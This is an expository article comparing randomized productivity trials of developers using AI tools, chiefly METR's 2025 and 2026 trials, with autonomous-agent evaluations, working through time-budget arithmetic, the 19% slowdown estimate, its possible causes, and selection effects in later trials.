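# Human-assisted productivity trials and autonomous-agent evaluations as evidence of AI capability

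## Two questions about an AI agent and the tests that answer them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. Researchers use two main kinds of test to judge how capable agents are. In a productivity trial, they randomly assign AI access to people or tasks, or randomly assign people to different models, and compare the time taken or the output. In an autonomous-agent evaluation, they have the agent do a task without human help and score the result.

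In 2025, autonomous-agent evaluations and human-assisted productivity trials seemed to contradict each other. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, had run both. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, working alone, finished about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they were randomly assigned to be allowed AI tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models they mostly used.

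One possible explanation is how companies train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A training environment is the set of simulated tasks, tools and scoring rules used in this process. It often relies on automatic scoring, which is grading by code, such as unit tests, without human judgement. METR's *Research Update* suggests that agents have become better at work that code can grade than at work that it cannot, so automatically scored evaluations overstate how useful agents are in practice. The realism gap is the difference between training environments and real working conditions, and the loss of performance it causes.

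The slowdown is weak evidence that the agent performs worse at work than in the test until we know how much of the slowdown could occur without such a gap. Simple arithmetic shows that a person can lose time with an agent that performs equally well in both settings.

### What each test estimates

A productivity trial compares people who have AI with similar people who do not, rather than comparing people with the agent. Becker and colleagues divide the expected completion time with AI allowed by the expected time with AI disallowed, then subtract one, so a result of +19% means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Random assignment makes the two sets of tasks alike on average, so the researchers can attribute the difference to AI access. However, the trial measures the effect of allowing AI, since the programmers could ignore the tools on any task where they expected no help.

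Trials measure what is usually called uplift, the change in a person's speed, output or success that comes from access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards, lists several conflicting senses of the word. The UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out with AI, while OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, with no person involved. Uplift can also be negative, although the word suggests a gain.

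A trial can estimate only the average effect of AI on completion time. Each task is done once, with AI or without it, so the time saved on any single task is unknown. The choice of average also matters, because one valid average can show a slowdown while another shows a saving. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, constructs a case in which the geometric mean of the time ratios rises by 10.5% with AI while total hours fall by 10.4%. This happens because the tool slows down the typical task but speeds up the long ones, which account for most of the hours.

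An autonomous-agent evaluation estimates the probability that an AI agent will succeed at a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR staff combine the model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. They try the combination on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they launch six independent runs on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and check suspicious runs for cheating. Elicitation is the work done on prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out what a model can do.

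The result is therefore the chance that one model, in one scaffold, within one budget, satisfies one scoring rule. Agent competence means what the agent can produce alone under such stated conditions, and it changes when they change. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, had experts compare models' work with that of human professionals. When a prompt told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them, experts preferred the same model's work 5 percentage points more often.

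Neither quantity determines the other. The evaluation does not measure how long the person would have needed to do the task, write the request, or check the answer. The trial does not show whether the agent could have finished alone, because people interrupt it, take over halfway, or never start it. The two are easiest to confuse when the result is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Because a horizon is given in hours of human work, it can look like hours saved. METR (2026) warns that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks. Converting a horizon to a speedup would require measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, and METR thinks this would take much richer data, such as screen recordings.

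### The time budget

Call the time that a task takes without AI T₀. With AI, the person first spends some time on interaction overhead, o: the active time that goes into prompting the agent, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Then comes repair time, f, the human time needed to bring the output to the required standard. The task takes o + f in total, so the person gains only if

o + f < T₀.

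Even a flawless agent (f = 0) leaves the overhead in place, so the speedup cannot exceed T₀/o. Lijo states this as a general ceiling and compares it to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. GDPval's tasks take a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a deliverable takes 109. GPT-5 produces its version in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than the professional, but if someone reviews every deliverable, the speedup cannot exceed about 3.6 times, however good the work is.

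People do not always repair. Someone may look at the output, use it if it is good, and otherwise throw it away and do the task from scratch. Let p be the probability that it is good. The overhead falls due every time, and with probability 1 − p the whole of T₀ comes on top, which gives an expected time of

o + (1 − p)T₀.

This is less than T₀ only if o is less than pT₀, the time the person can expect to avoid. The rule therefore amounts to accepting the overhead only when the expected saving exceeds it.

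Patwardhan and colleagues use this formula, with model time plus review time as the overhead and the rate at which experts prefer the model's work as p. For GPT-4o, an older model whose work the experts preferred 12.5% of the time, the expected saving is about 50 minutes and the overhead is 110 minutes, so a professional who tries the model first works at 0.87 times normal speed. For GPT-5, p is 39%, the expected saving is about 158 minutes and the overhead is 114 minutes, which raises the speed to 1.12 times normal. The change from a loss to a gain comes entirely from the higher p, since the overhead hardly changed.

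The 1.12 times speedup assumes that every deliverable the expert does not prefer has to be completely redone. Lijo varies the time needed to fix such work from none to that of a full redo and obtains speedups between 1.12 and 3.56 times. Patwardhan and colleagues' check on GPT-5's losing deliverables suggests that assuming a full redo is often too pessimistic, because the most common verdict on them was "acceptable but subpar". However, the formula leaves out the time spent writing the prompt, which would reduce the speedup.

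A third way of working is to ask again until the output is good. If every attempt has the same chance p, the person needs 1/p attempts on average and spends o/p minutes. This saves time when o/p < T₀, which is again the condition o < pT₀. The software developer Glyph (2025) reached the same threshold independently in *The Futzing Fraction*, by dividing the time per attempt (writing, inference and checking, plus the fee converted into time) by the probability of success times the human's own time. A result above one means the tool wastes time. Retrying therefore enlarges the gain or loss from trying once. In GDPval's figures, repeated attempts raise the speed with GPT-5 from 1.12 to 1.39 times normal and lower it with GPT-4o from 0.87 to 0.46.

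The assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success is doubtful. METR reports that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a first attempt has a 50% chance overall, but a second attempt after a failure has only about a 17% chance, because the failure makes it more likely that the agent never succeeds on that task. A person who relies on the average success rate when deciding whether to prompt again will lose more time than the formula predicts. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an opposite effect, in which the professional learns from the failed attempt and writes a better prompt.

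### A worked example

METR's *Research Update* gives one set of inputs from software work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two of the code repositories in the slowdown trial. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average, so T₀ is 78 minutes. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, so p is 0.38. METR estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average.

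The agent saves time only if prompting, waiting and reviewing together take less than the break-even overhead. That overhead is about 30 minutes (0.38 × 78) if the person discards failed output and redoes the task, and 36 minutes (78 − 42) if the person repairs the output instead.

This calculation is only an illustration because its inputs are rough. METR gives the 38% success rate a margin of 19 percentage points either way, which alone could put the 30-minute result anywhere from 15 to 44 minutes. METR calls its repair times very rough and subjective, and they were estimated by its own reviewers, not the maintainers who knew the code. The 38% is also too high for this purpose, because it counts code that passed tests, and METR estimated that even this code needed another 26 minutes of work before a maintainer would accept it. Multiplying the two averages also overstates the result. Agents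 succeed less often on longer tasks, where there is more time to save, so the true average of p times T₀ is below 30 minutes.

The example also does not reproduce the trial. With a 42-minute repair, the overhead would have to reach about 51 minutes before a 78-minute task took 19% longer. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, programmers spent 4% of their time waiting for AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output, which is far less than that overhead, even with some allowance for prompting. The programmers evidently mixed their own coding with the AI's instead of handing over whole tasks and then repairing the result, so a budget with two terms describes their work only loosely.

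T₀ depends as much on the person as on the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. Suppose a newcomer needs five times as long as the maintainer in the example, or 390 minutes. With the same agent and the same p, the newcomer's break-even overhead is 148 minutes instead of 30. Reviewing unfamiliar code also takes longer, but it would have to take much longer to cancel the difference. The agent would get the same evaluation score in both cases, while a trial could show a large gain among newcomers and a loss among maintainers.

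All of this assumes that the finished work meets the same standard with AI as without. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it unchanged and finishes in six. If a trial measures only time, the second analyst does better despite leaving the errors in. Lijo proposes having auditors inspect the final work from both arms of a trial, without knowing which is which, and reporting the difference in errors beside the difference in time. If AI saves time but lets more errors through, dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the time per error at which the tool stops saving time overall. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and adds three errors per hundred tasks is worth using only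 if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

### When the person does other work during the wait

The overhead so far includes waiting, which is right for someone who watches the agent work. Someone who switches to another task gets most of that time back. If the overhead on the 78-minute task is 40 minutes, with 25 for prompting and review and 15 for waiting, the expected total under the discard-and-redo rule is 40 + 48, or 88 minutes, ten more than without AI. If the person does useful work during the wait, the task takes 25 + 48, or 73 minutes of their time, five fewer than without AI.

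The task still finishes 88 minutes after it began. This is a slowdown in elapsed time but a saving in labour, and a trial will report one or the other depending on what participants record. The saving disappears if the person needs more than five minutes to get back into the task.

In early 2025 this mattered little, since waiting took only 4% of the programmers' time. It matters more once agents run for longer and one person supervises several. In the example, each task needs 73 minutes of a person's attention even if they never wait, so extra agents cannot raise output above one task per 73 minutes. METR (2026), in its February update on a later trial, considers its records of time per task unreliable for developers who run several agents at once, because it is hard to assign each minute to a single task. Counting finished tasks avoids that problem, but Becker and colleagues point out that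 AI may lead people to split their work into more and smaller pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review), which would raise the count without any increase in the work done.

### Four combinations

An agent can be strong or weak on its own, and a person can work faster or slower with it. Each of the four combinations has at least one plausible cause.

Most people expect a strong agent to make the person using it faster. This is likely when the task is self-contained, the work is easy to check and the person starts with no advantage over the agent. In an experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers had to write a basic web server that passed automatic tests. They could see the tests, which left them much less to review themselves. Those with an AI assistant finished 56% sooner.

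A strong agent can also slow down the person using it. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, describes an expert who already knows the solution and only has to type it in, so explaining the task to an AI is extra work. He adds that delegating one task can slow down later ones, which the time spent on a single task does not show. If one part of a job depends on knowing how an earlier part was done, a person who delegated the earlier part must first reconstruct it, and doing both parts themselves may be quicker. Becker also conjectures that people might need to see correct suggestions 95 to 99% of the time before they stop checking each one closely. An agent that succeeds half the time would score well on a hard evaluation, but people would still need to check its work every time.

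A person may still work faster with a weak agent, because a failed attempt can be most of the way to a solution. In the worked example, an agent that never produced acceptable code would still save time if each attempt needed 42 minutes of repair and the overhead stayed under 36 minutes. An evaluation that scores only complete success would give that agent zero. A person may also be faster because they accept the agent's mistakes, which is a worse way to save time. Lijo recounts an experiment with management consultants on a task that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38, but 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI.

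In the remaining case, a weak agent and a slower person, the agent's weakness is not enough to explain the slowdown. People in a trial such as METR's are free not to use the AI, and if they knew p and o for each task, they would use it only where it saved time, so access would not slow them down on average. The same reasoning applies to slowdowns with a strong agent. Some people may accept a loss of time because working with AI is less effort. Others misjudge when AI will save time, as the programmers in METR's trial apparently did, since they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Improving that judgement also takes time, because people learn how often an agent succeeds on a kind of task by letting it try and checking the results, and each attempt adds the overhead again.

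## Randomized trials of developers with early AI tools

The first randomized trials of AI coding tools found large gains. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran the web-server experiment described above, published as *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Programmers who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished 56% sooner. Three of the paper's four authors worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the experiment had 95 participants and that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect.

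*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial with 96 engineers at Google. Those with AI were about 21% faster, after the researchers controlled for other factors.

Both trials used synthetic tasks, which researchers set for the experiment. The times are easy to compare because everyone does the same job. But synthetic tasks also make a large time saving more likely, because they are self-contained and no participant has years of experience with the code. Becker and colleagues add that the web server probably resembles many programs in the models' training data, which gives the AI an advantage it would not have on most software work.

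Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied ordinary work instead. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave a random subset of their developers access to a coding assistant that suggests completions. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

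This trial counted pull requests, and that count can rise when people split the same work into smaller pieces. It can also miss a gain if people use the time they save to attempt larger tasks. Someone who completes 26% more tasks in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each (1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.79), so if the count reflects real work, the companies' result is about the same size as Google's.

### METR's trial in early 2025

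Becker and colleagues wanted to study real tasks and measure an outcome that AI could not change just by changing how people divided their work. Between February and June 2025, they studied 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. The projects were about ten years old on average and had 1.1 million lines of code.

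Each developer listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split longer ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. Because the tasks were listed first, developers could not appear more productive with AI by splitting the same work into more tasks.

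When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search and edit files and run commands. METR paid for subscriptions and gave each developer a half-hour introductory call, in which they had to get the agent to change a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it. When AI was not allowed, developers could use search engines but not generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models.

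The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They submitted their work as pull requests, which another developer typically reviewed, and reported the active time they had spent before and after the review. The reported time therefore includes any fixes needed to satisfy reviewers, which makes it harder to save time by submitting worse work. METR paid the developers $150 an hour rather than per task, because paying per task might have encouraged them to rush or to split their tasks.

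### How the 19% was estimated

In symbols, the change in completion time that Becker and colleagues measure is

S = E[completion time with AI allowed] ÷ E[completion time with AI disallowed] − 1,

where E stands for the expected, or average, value.

Dividing the two raw averages gives an increase of 34%. Becker and colleagues consider this too high, because by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI on average, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. To correct for this, the researchers fit a regression:

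log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ.

Here Tᵢ is the time that task i took, AIᵢ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, Fᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty, and εᵢ is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Developers made the forecasts before the coin toss, so the toss could not influence them, and including the forecasts reduces noise without introducing bias.

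The coefficient β is the change in the logarithm of time, so S equals e^β − 1. A β of about 0.17 corresponds to the reported 19% increase. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%.

Converting β to S assumes that the unexplained part of the time varies equally with and without AI. The assumption is needed because a regression on logarithms compares geometric means, while S compares ordinary averages. If AI made times more erratic, with a few tasks taking far longer than expected, the ordinary average would rise by more than e^β − 1. Becker and colleagues report that their checks support the assumption, and that other estimators, including the raw ratio, also show a slowdown.

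The estimate is also fairly stable when the researchers change how they measure time. Twenty-seven pull requests were still unreviewed when the study ended, so the researchers filled in the average time for changes after review. In an extreme test, they assumed an hour of such work for the unreviewed tasks in one group and none in the other, and the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which group received the hour. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own reports.

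The small number of developers is a more serious limit. The standard interval treats the tasks as the source of uncertainty. Becker and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the developers, then the tasks within each, and got a somewhat wider interval. Since the lower end of the standard interval is only +2%, even a slightly wider one could include zero. The trial is good evidence against a large speedup among these developers, but much weaker evidence that AI slowed them down.

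### What people expected

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The 34 economists METR asked predicted an average reduction of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. METR had given these experts details of the study design and the projects, and offered them money for accurate forecasts.

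METR (2025), in an account of how it publicized the trial, considers this gap better supported than the slowdown and more likely to apply elsewhere. The interval's lower end is close to zero, so the slowdown is less certain, but it is still 22 percentage points from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made. Even if AI had no effect on their speed, they overestimated its benefit by 20 percentage points.

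The retrospective estimate is a general impression. In the exit survey, each developer gave one number for all their tasks instead of estimating how long each task would have taken without AI. METR weighted the answers by how many tasks each developer had done.

The developers were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, but they were much better at judging how long tasks would take relative to one another. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for those without.

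### Where the time went

Most developers recorded their screens while they worked. METR had people with programming experience watch 128 of the recordings and label what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. These recordings total 143 hours, or 29% of the time developers spent in the study. The researchers discarded broken recordings, cases of cheating and recordings whose length differed by more than 20% from the reported time, which left 74.

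With AI allowed, developers spent smaller shares of their time on writing code and on reading and searching for information. They instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it (4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (9%). They were also idle, with no activity on the screen, for a somewhat larger share of the time.

A rough calculation shows how these shares could add up to a slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. Waiting, reviewing and cleaning up would take about 15 of the 119 minutes. If prompting and extra idling took more than another four minutes, the added activities would exceed the 19-minute slowdown, and time saved on coding and searching would have to offset the excess.

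The idle time may be a side effect of waiting for the AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant named Ruby describes opening Facebook or X while a prompt was running and staying there much longer than the prompt took. Ruby adds that this happened much less during the trial than at other times, so the habit may waste more time in ordinary work than the recordings suggest.

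The shares are approximate because the recordings are not a random sample. METR labelled shorter recordings first so it could label more in total, and many developers did not record small changes they made after a review.

### Twenty-one possible causes

To explain the slowdown, Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have contributed and checked each against surveys, interviews, recordings and subsets of the data. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence that six did not, and unclear or mixed evidence for the other ten. They call this analysis speculative because the trial is too small for firm conclusions about so many subsets.

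Developers' overoptimism about AI is one of the five factors. People who believe a tool saves them time keep using it where it slows them down.

Another possible factor in the slowdown is how well the developers knew their projects. Before each task in the later part of the trial, they rated their previous experience with that kind of task and how much documentation they would need. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on tasks for which they expected to need little documentation. Comments from the interviews fit this pattern. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project) thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a specialized part of the code, saw no way the agent could do better there than they could.

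The size and complexity of the projects probably contributed as well. Developers described the AI editing unrelated parts of a large file, or introducing as many errors as it fixed when reorganizing large amounts of code. A related cause is that the developers knew things about the code that they had never written down. A maintainer may know that an odd line must stay because older versions of the software depend on it, but an agent that reads only the code can easily remove it.

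Low reliability is the last of the five. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of the AI's code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and writing the solution by hand. Ruby also mentions repeatedly losing time to the same small violations of the project's conventions.

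The remaining 16 candidates are in the table.

| Possible cause | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse of AI because of the experiment | Unclear | Some developers reported it, but those who used AI as normal had a similar slowdown |
| Unusual tasks | Unclear | Developers called the tasks standard, but shorter than their usual work |
| AI leading people to do more on each task | Unclear | Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI (p = 0.16), but those who reported doing extra work slowed down less |
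| Order of tasks | Unclear | Developers chose the order after the coin toss; none reported saving their best hours for work without AI |
| Who took part | Unclear | People who rely heavily on AI may have declined to join |
| Preferring ease to speed | Unclear | Some found work with AI less effortful, and 69% continued to use Cursor afterwards |
| Weaker first versions of pull requests | Unclear | Changes after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, which is not a significant difference |
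| Poor skill with the tools | Unclear | Discussed below |
| Slow responses from the AI | Unclear | Waiting took 4% of the time, and developers disagreed about whether it mattered |
| Weak elicitation | Unclear | Discussed below |
| An unfamiliar editor | Unlikely | Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer |
| Cheating, or too little use of AI | Unlikely | AI appears in 3 of 54 recordings where METR disallowed it, and is absent from 16.4% of those where METR allowed it |
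| Unfinished tasks | Unlikely | Developers who left no assigned task unfinished took 21% longer |
| The way of measuring time | Unlikely | Other measures gave similar results |
| The statistical method | Unlikely | Other estimators gave similar results |
| Outdated models | Unlikely | Developers mostly used leading models of the time |

Only some of these causes could reflect a realism gap. Large projects and unwritten knowledge may be missing from a training environment, so an agent that does well in training could do worse with them. Low reliability could have the same origin, although the agent might simply be unreliable everywhere. Overoptimism is a fault in the user's judgement. Familiarity makes the person faster without making the agent worse, so it would produce a slowdown even if the agent worked as well here as in training. Becker and colleagues do not estimate each cause's contribution,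 so their result does not show how much of the 19% slowdown, if any, comes from a realism gap.

### Experience with the tools

The most common objection to the trial is that the developers had not yet learned to use the tools. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor. He suspected that AI-assisted programming is much harder to learn than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who had only begun to learn it.

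Becker and colleagues checked in three ways whether inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown. They compared the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before with the rest and found a similar slowdown in both groups. They excluded up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks, and the slowdown barely changed. They also grouped tasks by the developer's hours of Cursor experience at the time, adding the hours reported from before the trial to those spent on AI-allowed tasks during it. More experience did not clearly reduce the slowdown across the first 50 hours.

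Only one developer in the original data had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI. Supporters of the learning-curve explanation emphasized this case. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reported a 38% increase in speed for that person but warned that one developer's result is weak evidence about the whole group. Becker and colleagues themselves wrote that developers who are highly skilled with the tool might benefit from it.

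A later footnote in the paper weakens this evidence considerably. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and adding their tasks to the group with over 50 hours of experience changes the estimated speedup from roughly 25% to roughly zero. The researchers left the original figure in place to treat all developers' reports the same way, so readers who see only the figure will miss the correction.

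The group had only two people, so an estimate near zero does not show that long experience is useless. Even a larger group might not reveal the effect of experience, because METR did not assign experience at random. People who find a tool helpful are more likely to spend a hundred hours with it, so experienced users might do better even if practice taught them nothing.

Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's trial, replied to Willison, who published the response. Rush first argued that inexperience does not explain why METR's result is different, because some earlier trials found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools than METR's developers had. This is a good argument against inexperience as the only cause. But writing a small web server may require much less skill with AI than changing an existing codebase of a million lines, so inexperience could still have mattered more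 in METR's trial.

Rush also said that over 90% of the developers had reasonable experience of prompting language models, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill before the result was known. The general opinion at the time was that Cursor was easy for anyone used to Visual Studio Code, the popular editor on which it is based. METR had also told the expert forecasters about the developers' experience, and they still predicted a large speedup. The preliminary figure they saw for prior use of Cursor was even too low, at 25% instead of 44%. The forecasts show that few people expected a steep learning curve before the trial, but there may still have been one.

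Rush also replied that developers with a lot of AI experience might become worse at working without it. The trial would then show a larger speedup because work without AI had become slower, even if work with AI had not improved. A trial that recruits only heavy users therefore measures the value of AI to people who have come to depend on it, which may be useful to know but cannot replace the original estimate.

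Rush conceded that some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not test. The results are evidence against a short learning curve, in which people lose time for a few dozen hours and then recover, but they are compatible with a long one. Willison agreed that it was a mistake to look for a single cause. After reading the paper, he found the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects the most convincing explanation.

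### Whether the tools got enough out of the models

Better elicitation might also have changed the result. In an autonomous-agent evaluation, researchers can spend weeks improving a scaffold and give the agent a large token budget. The developers in METR's trial used Cursor's scaffold. They used its agent in 55% of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat in 48%, so most of them were using Cursor's best features at the time. But ordinary use of Cursor generates only a few thousand tokens at a time, and other research has found that models often do better when they generate more.

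One way to spend more would be to run many attempts in parallel, have another model judge them and show the developer only the best. This would raise the chance of good output without adding to the developer's reviewing time, but it could lengthen the wait, and the judge might choose badly. Nobody in the trial worked this way, so the trial provides no evidence about how much time it would save.

Becker and colleagues respond, as they do about experience, that the earlier trials also used few tokens and still found speedups. A small token budget therefore cannot explain the difference in results on its own. It could still be why AI failed to help on these tasks, if harder tasks benefit more from additional attempts, so the researchers classify elicitation as unclear.

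Some elicitation depends on the user. Ruby could have avoided many of the repeated style errors by saving standing instructions for the model, but had not got round to writing them. For developers expecting to do only a few AI-allowed tasks, writing such instructions might have taken more time than it saved. Someone who used the tool every day for a year would have more reason to write them.

METR gave a reason in its recruitment material to expect elicitation to matter less in a productivity trial than in an autonomous-agent evaluation. An agent working alone can fail because of a minor fault in its scaffold, while a person in a trial can notice that the model is stuck and help it. That help takes time, which the trial counts toward how long the task takes with AI.

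### The choice to use AI

The developers were free to ignore AI, so they would not have slowed down on average if they had always known when it would help. The 19% slowdown therefore reflects both how well the tools worked and how well the developers chose when to use them.

The recordings allow a rough estimate of the effect of using AI, as opposed to being allowed to use it. Developers used no AI in 16.4% of the labelled recordings where they could have. If permission alone had no effect on those tasks, and if the recordings are typical, the whole 19% slowdown came from the other 83.6%, where it would have been about 23% (19 ÷ 0.836). This figure is crude, but using AI probably slowed developers somewhat more than being allowed to use it did.

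The developers could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they were too willing to use it on the others. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they had forecast a larger speedup, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time. If they had used AI only on the most promising tasks, they would probably have avoided most of the slowdown, although the data do not show that they would have saved any time.

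Some developers may have knowingly traded speed for ease, but that cannot explain why they believed that AI had made them faster.

Requiring AI on every task would remove the developers' choice from the result, but it would also include tasks for which nobody would sensibly use AI. Neither this design nor one that only permits AI gives a single figure for how good the tool is. Someone deciding whether to give a team access needs to know the effect of permitting AI, including the developers' poor choices about when to use it, but those choices confound an estimate of what an agent can do.

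### What does not follow

Becker and colleagues list several conclusions that their evidence does not support. They do not claim that their 16 developers represent the profession, so the study does not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers. They expect that AI could help substantially on small new projects or in code that the developer does not know. The study provides no evidence about work outside software. It also does not show that AI never helped these developers, or that it would have slowed people with far more AI experience. According to the individual estimates, which are very imprecise, a quarter of the developers were faster with AI.

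The researchers also warn against applying the result to better uses of the same models, or to later models. Among the labelled recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers used versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 59% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%. OpenAI's GPT-4o accounted for most of the rest. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke praises the trial for testing leading models when many studies of AI still relied on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The models tested in the trial are now several generations old. METR's later trial, which began in August 2025, suggests a speedup, although METR considers its estimates unreliable.

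Becker and colleagues regard the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in real use than common benchmarks suggest. The developers' reports about large projects and unwritten knowledge support this, because many benchmarks leave such conditions out. The slowdown on its own is much weaker support, since the same agent can slow down a maintainer but save a newcomer time. Isolating the agent's contribution would require running it without the developer on tasks from the same projects and judging the results by the maintainers' standards, which METR later attempted on a small scale.

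## Later trials with developers who rely on AI

By the second half of 2025, many programmers did not want to work without AI, even for pay. This made it harder to measure how much AI helped them, because people in a productivity trial normally have to do some of their work without it.

METR began a second trial that August to measure how AI's effect had changed since its first trial, which found a 19% slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) and explained why they considered them unreliable.

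The trial included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new recruits, with a median of ten years' experience. METR has data on more than 800 of their tasks, from 143 repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. As before, developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each one. By this time, more open-source developers were using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

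### The measured speedup

Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence of a speedup.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the data, estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across all developers, but gave no interval. A rough precision-weighted average of METR's two estimates also gives a reduction of about 6%, with an interval from 17% less time to 5% more. A slowdown as large as the earlier 19% is therefore unlikely on the tasks that developers submitted, but AI may have had no effect.

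The difference between the trials is about two and a half standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. But better AI is only one possible reason. The returning developers had more time to learn the tools, and the new recruits worked on different kinds of projects. Heavy users may also have become slower at working without AI, as Rush suggested.

The results of such trials might also vary widely for unidentified reasons. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, 95% of repeated trials would give results between 55% less time and 193% more, even with no further progress in AI. The second trial's results are well within that range, but the range may be too wide for comparing METR's two trials, which used nearly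 the same method and shared ten developers.

METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It bases this on conversations with participants and considers the trial data only very weak evidence about the size of the change. The conversations are not strong evidence either, since developers in the first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

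METR distrusts its estimate mainly because of selection effects, which are biases that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Random assignment does not prevent them, because it applies only to the developers who agree to take part and the tasks they submit.

More developers than before told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and METR would pay them. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the research but also wanted to keep using AI. The developers who refuse for this reason expect the most from AI, so the trial is missing many of the most enthusiastic AI users.

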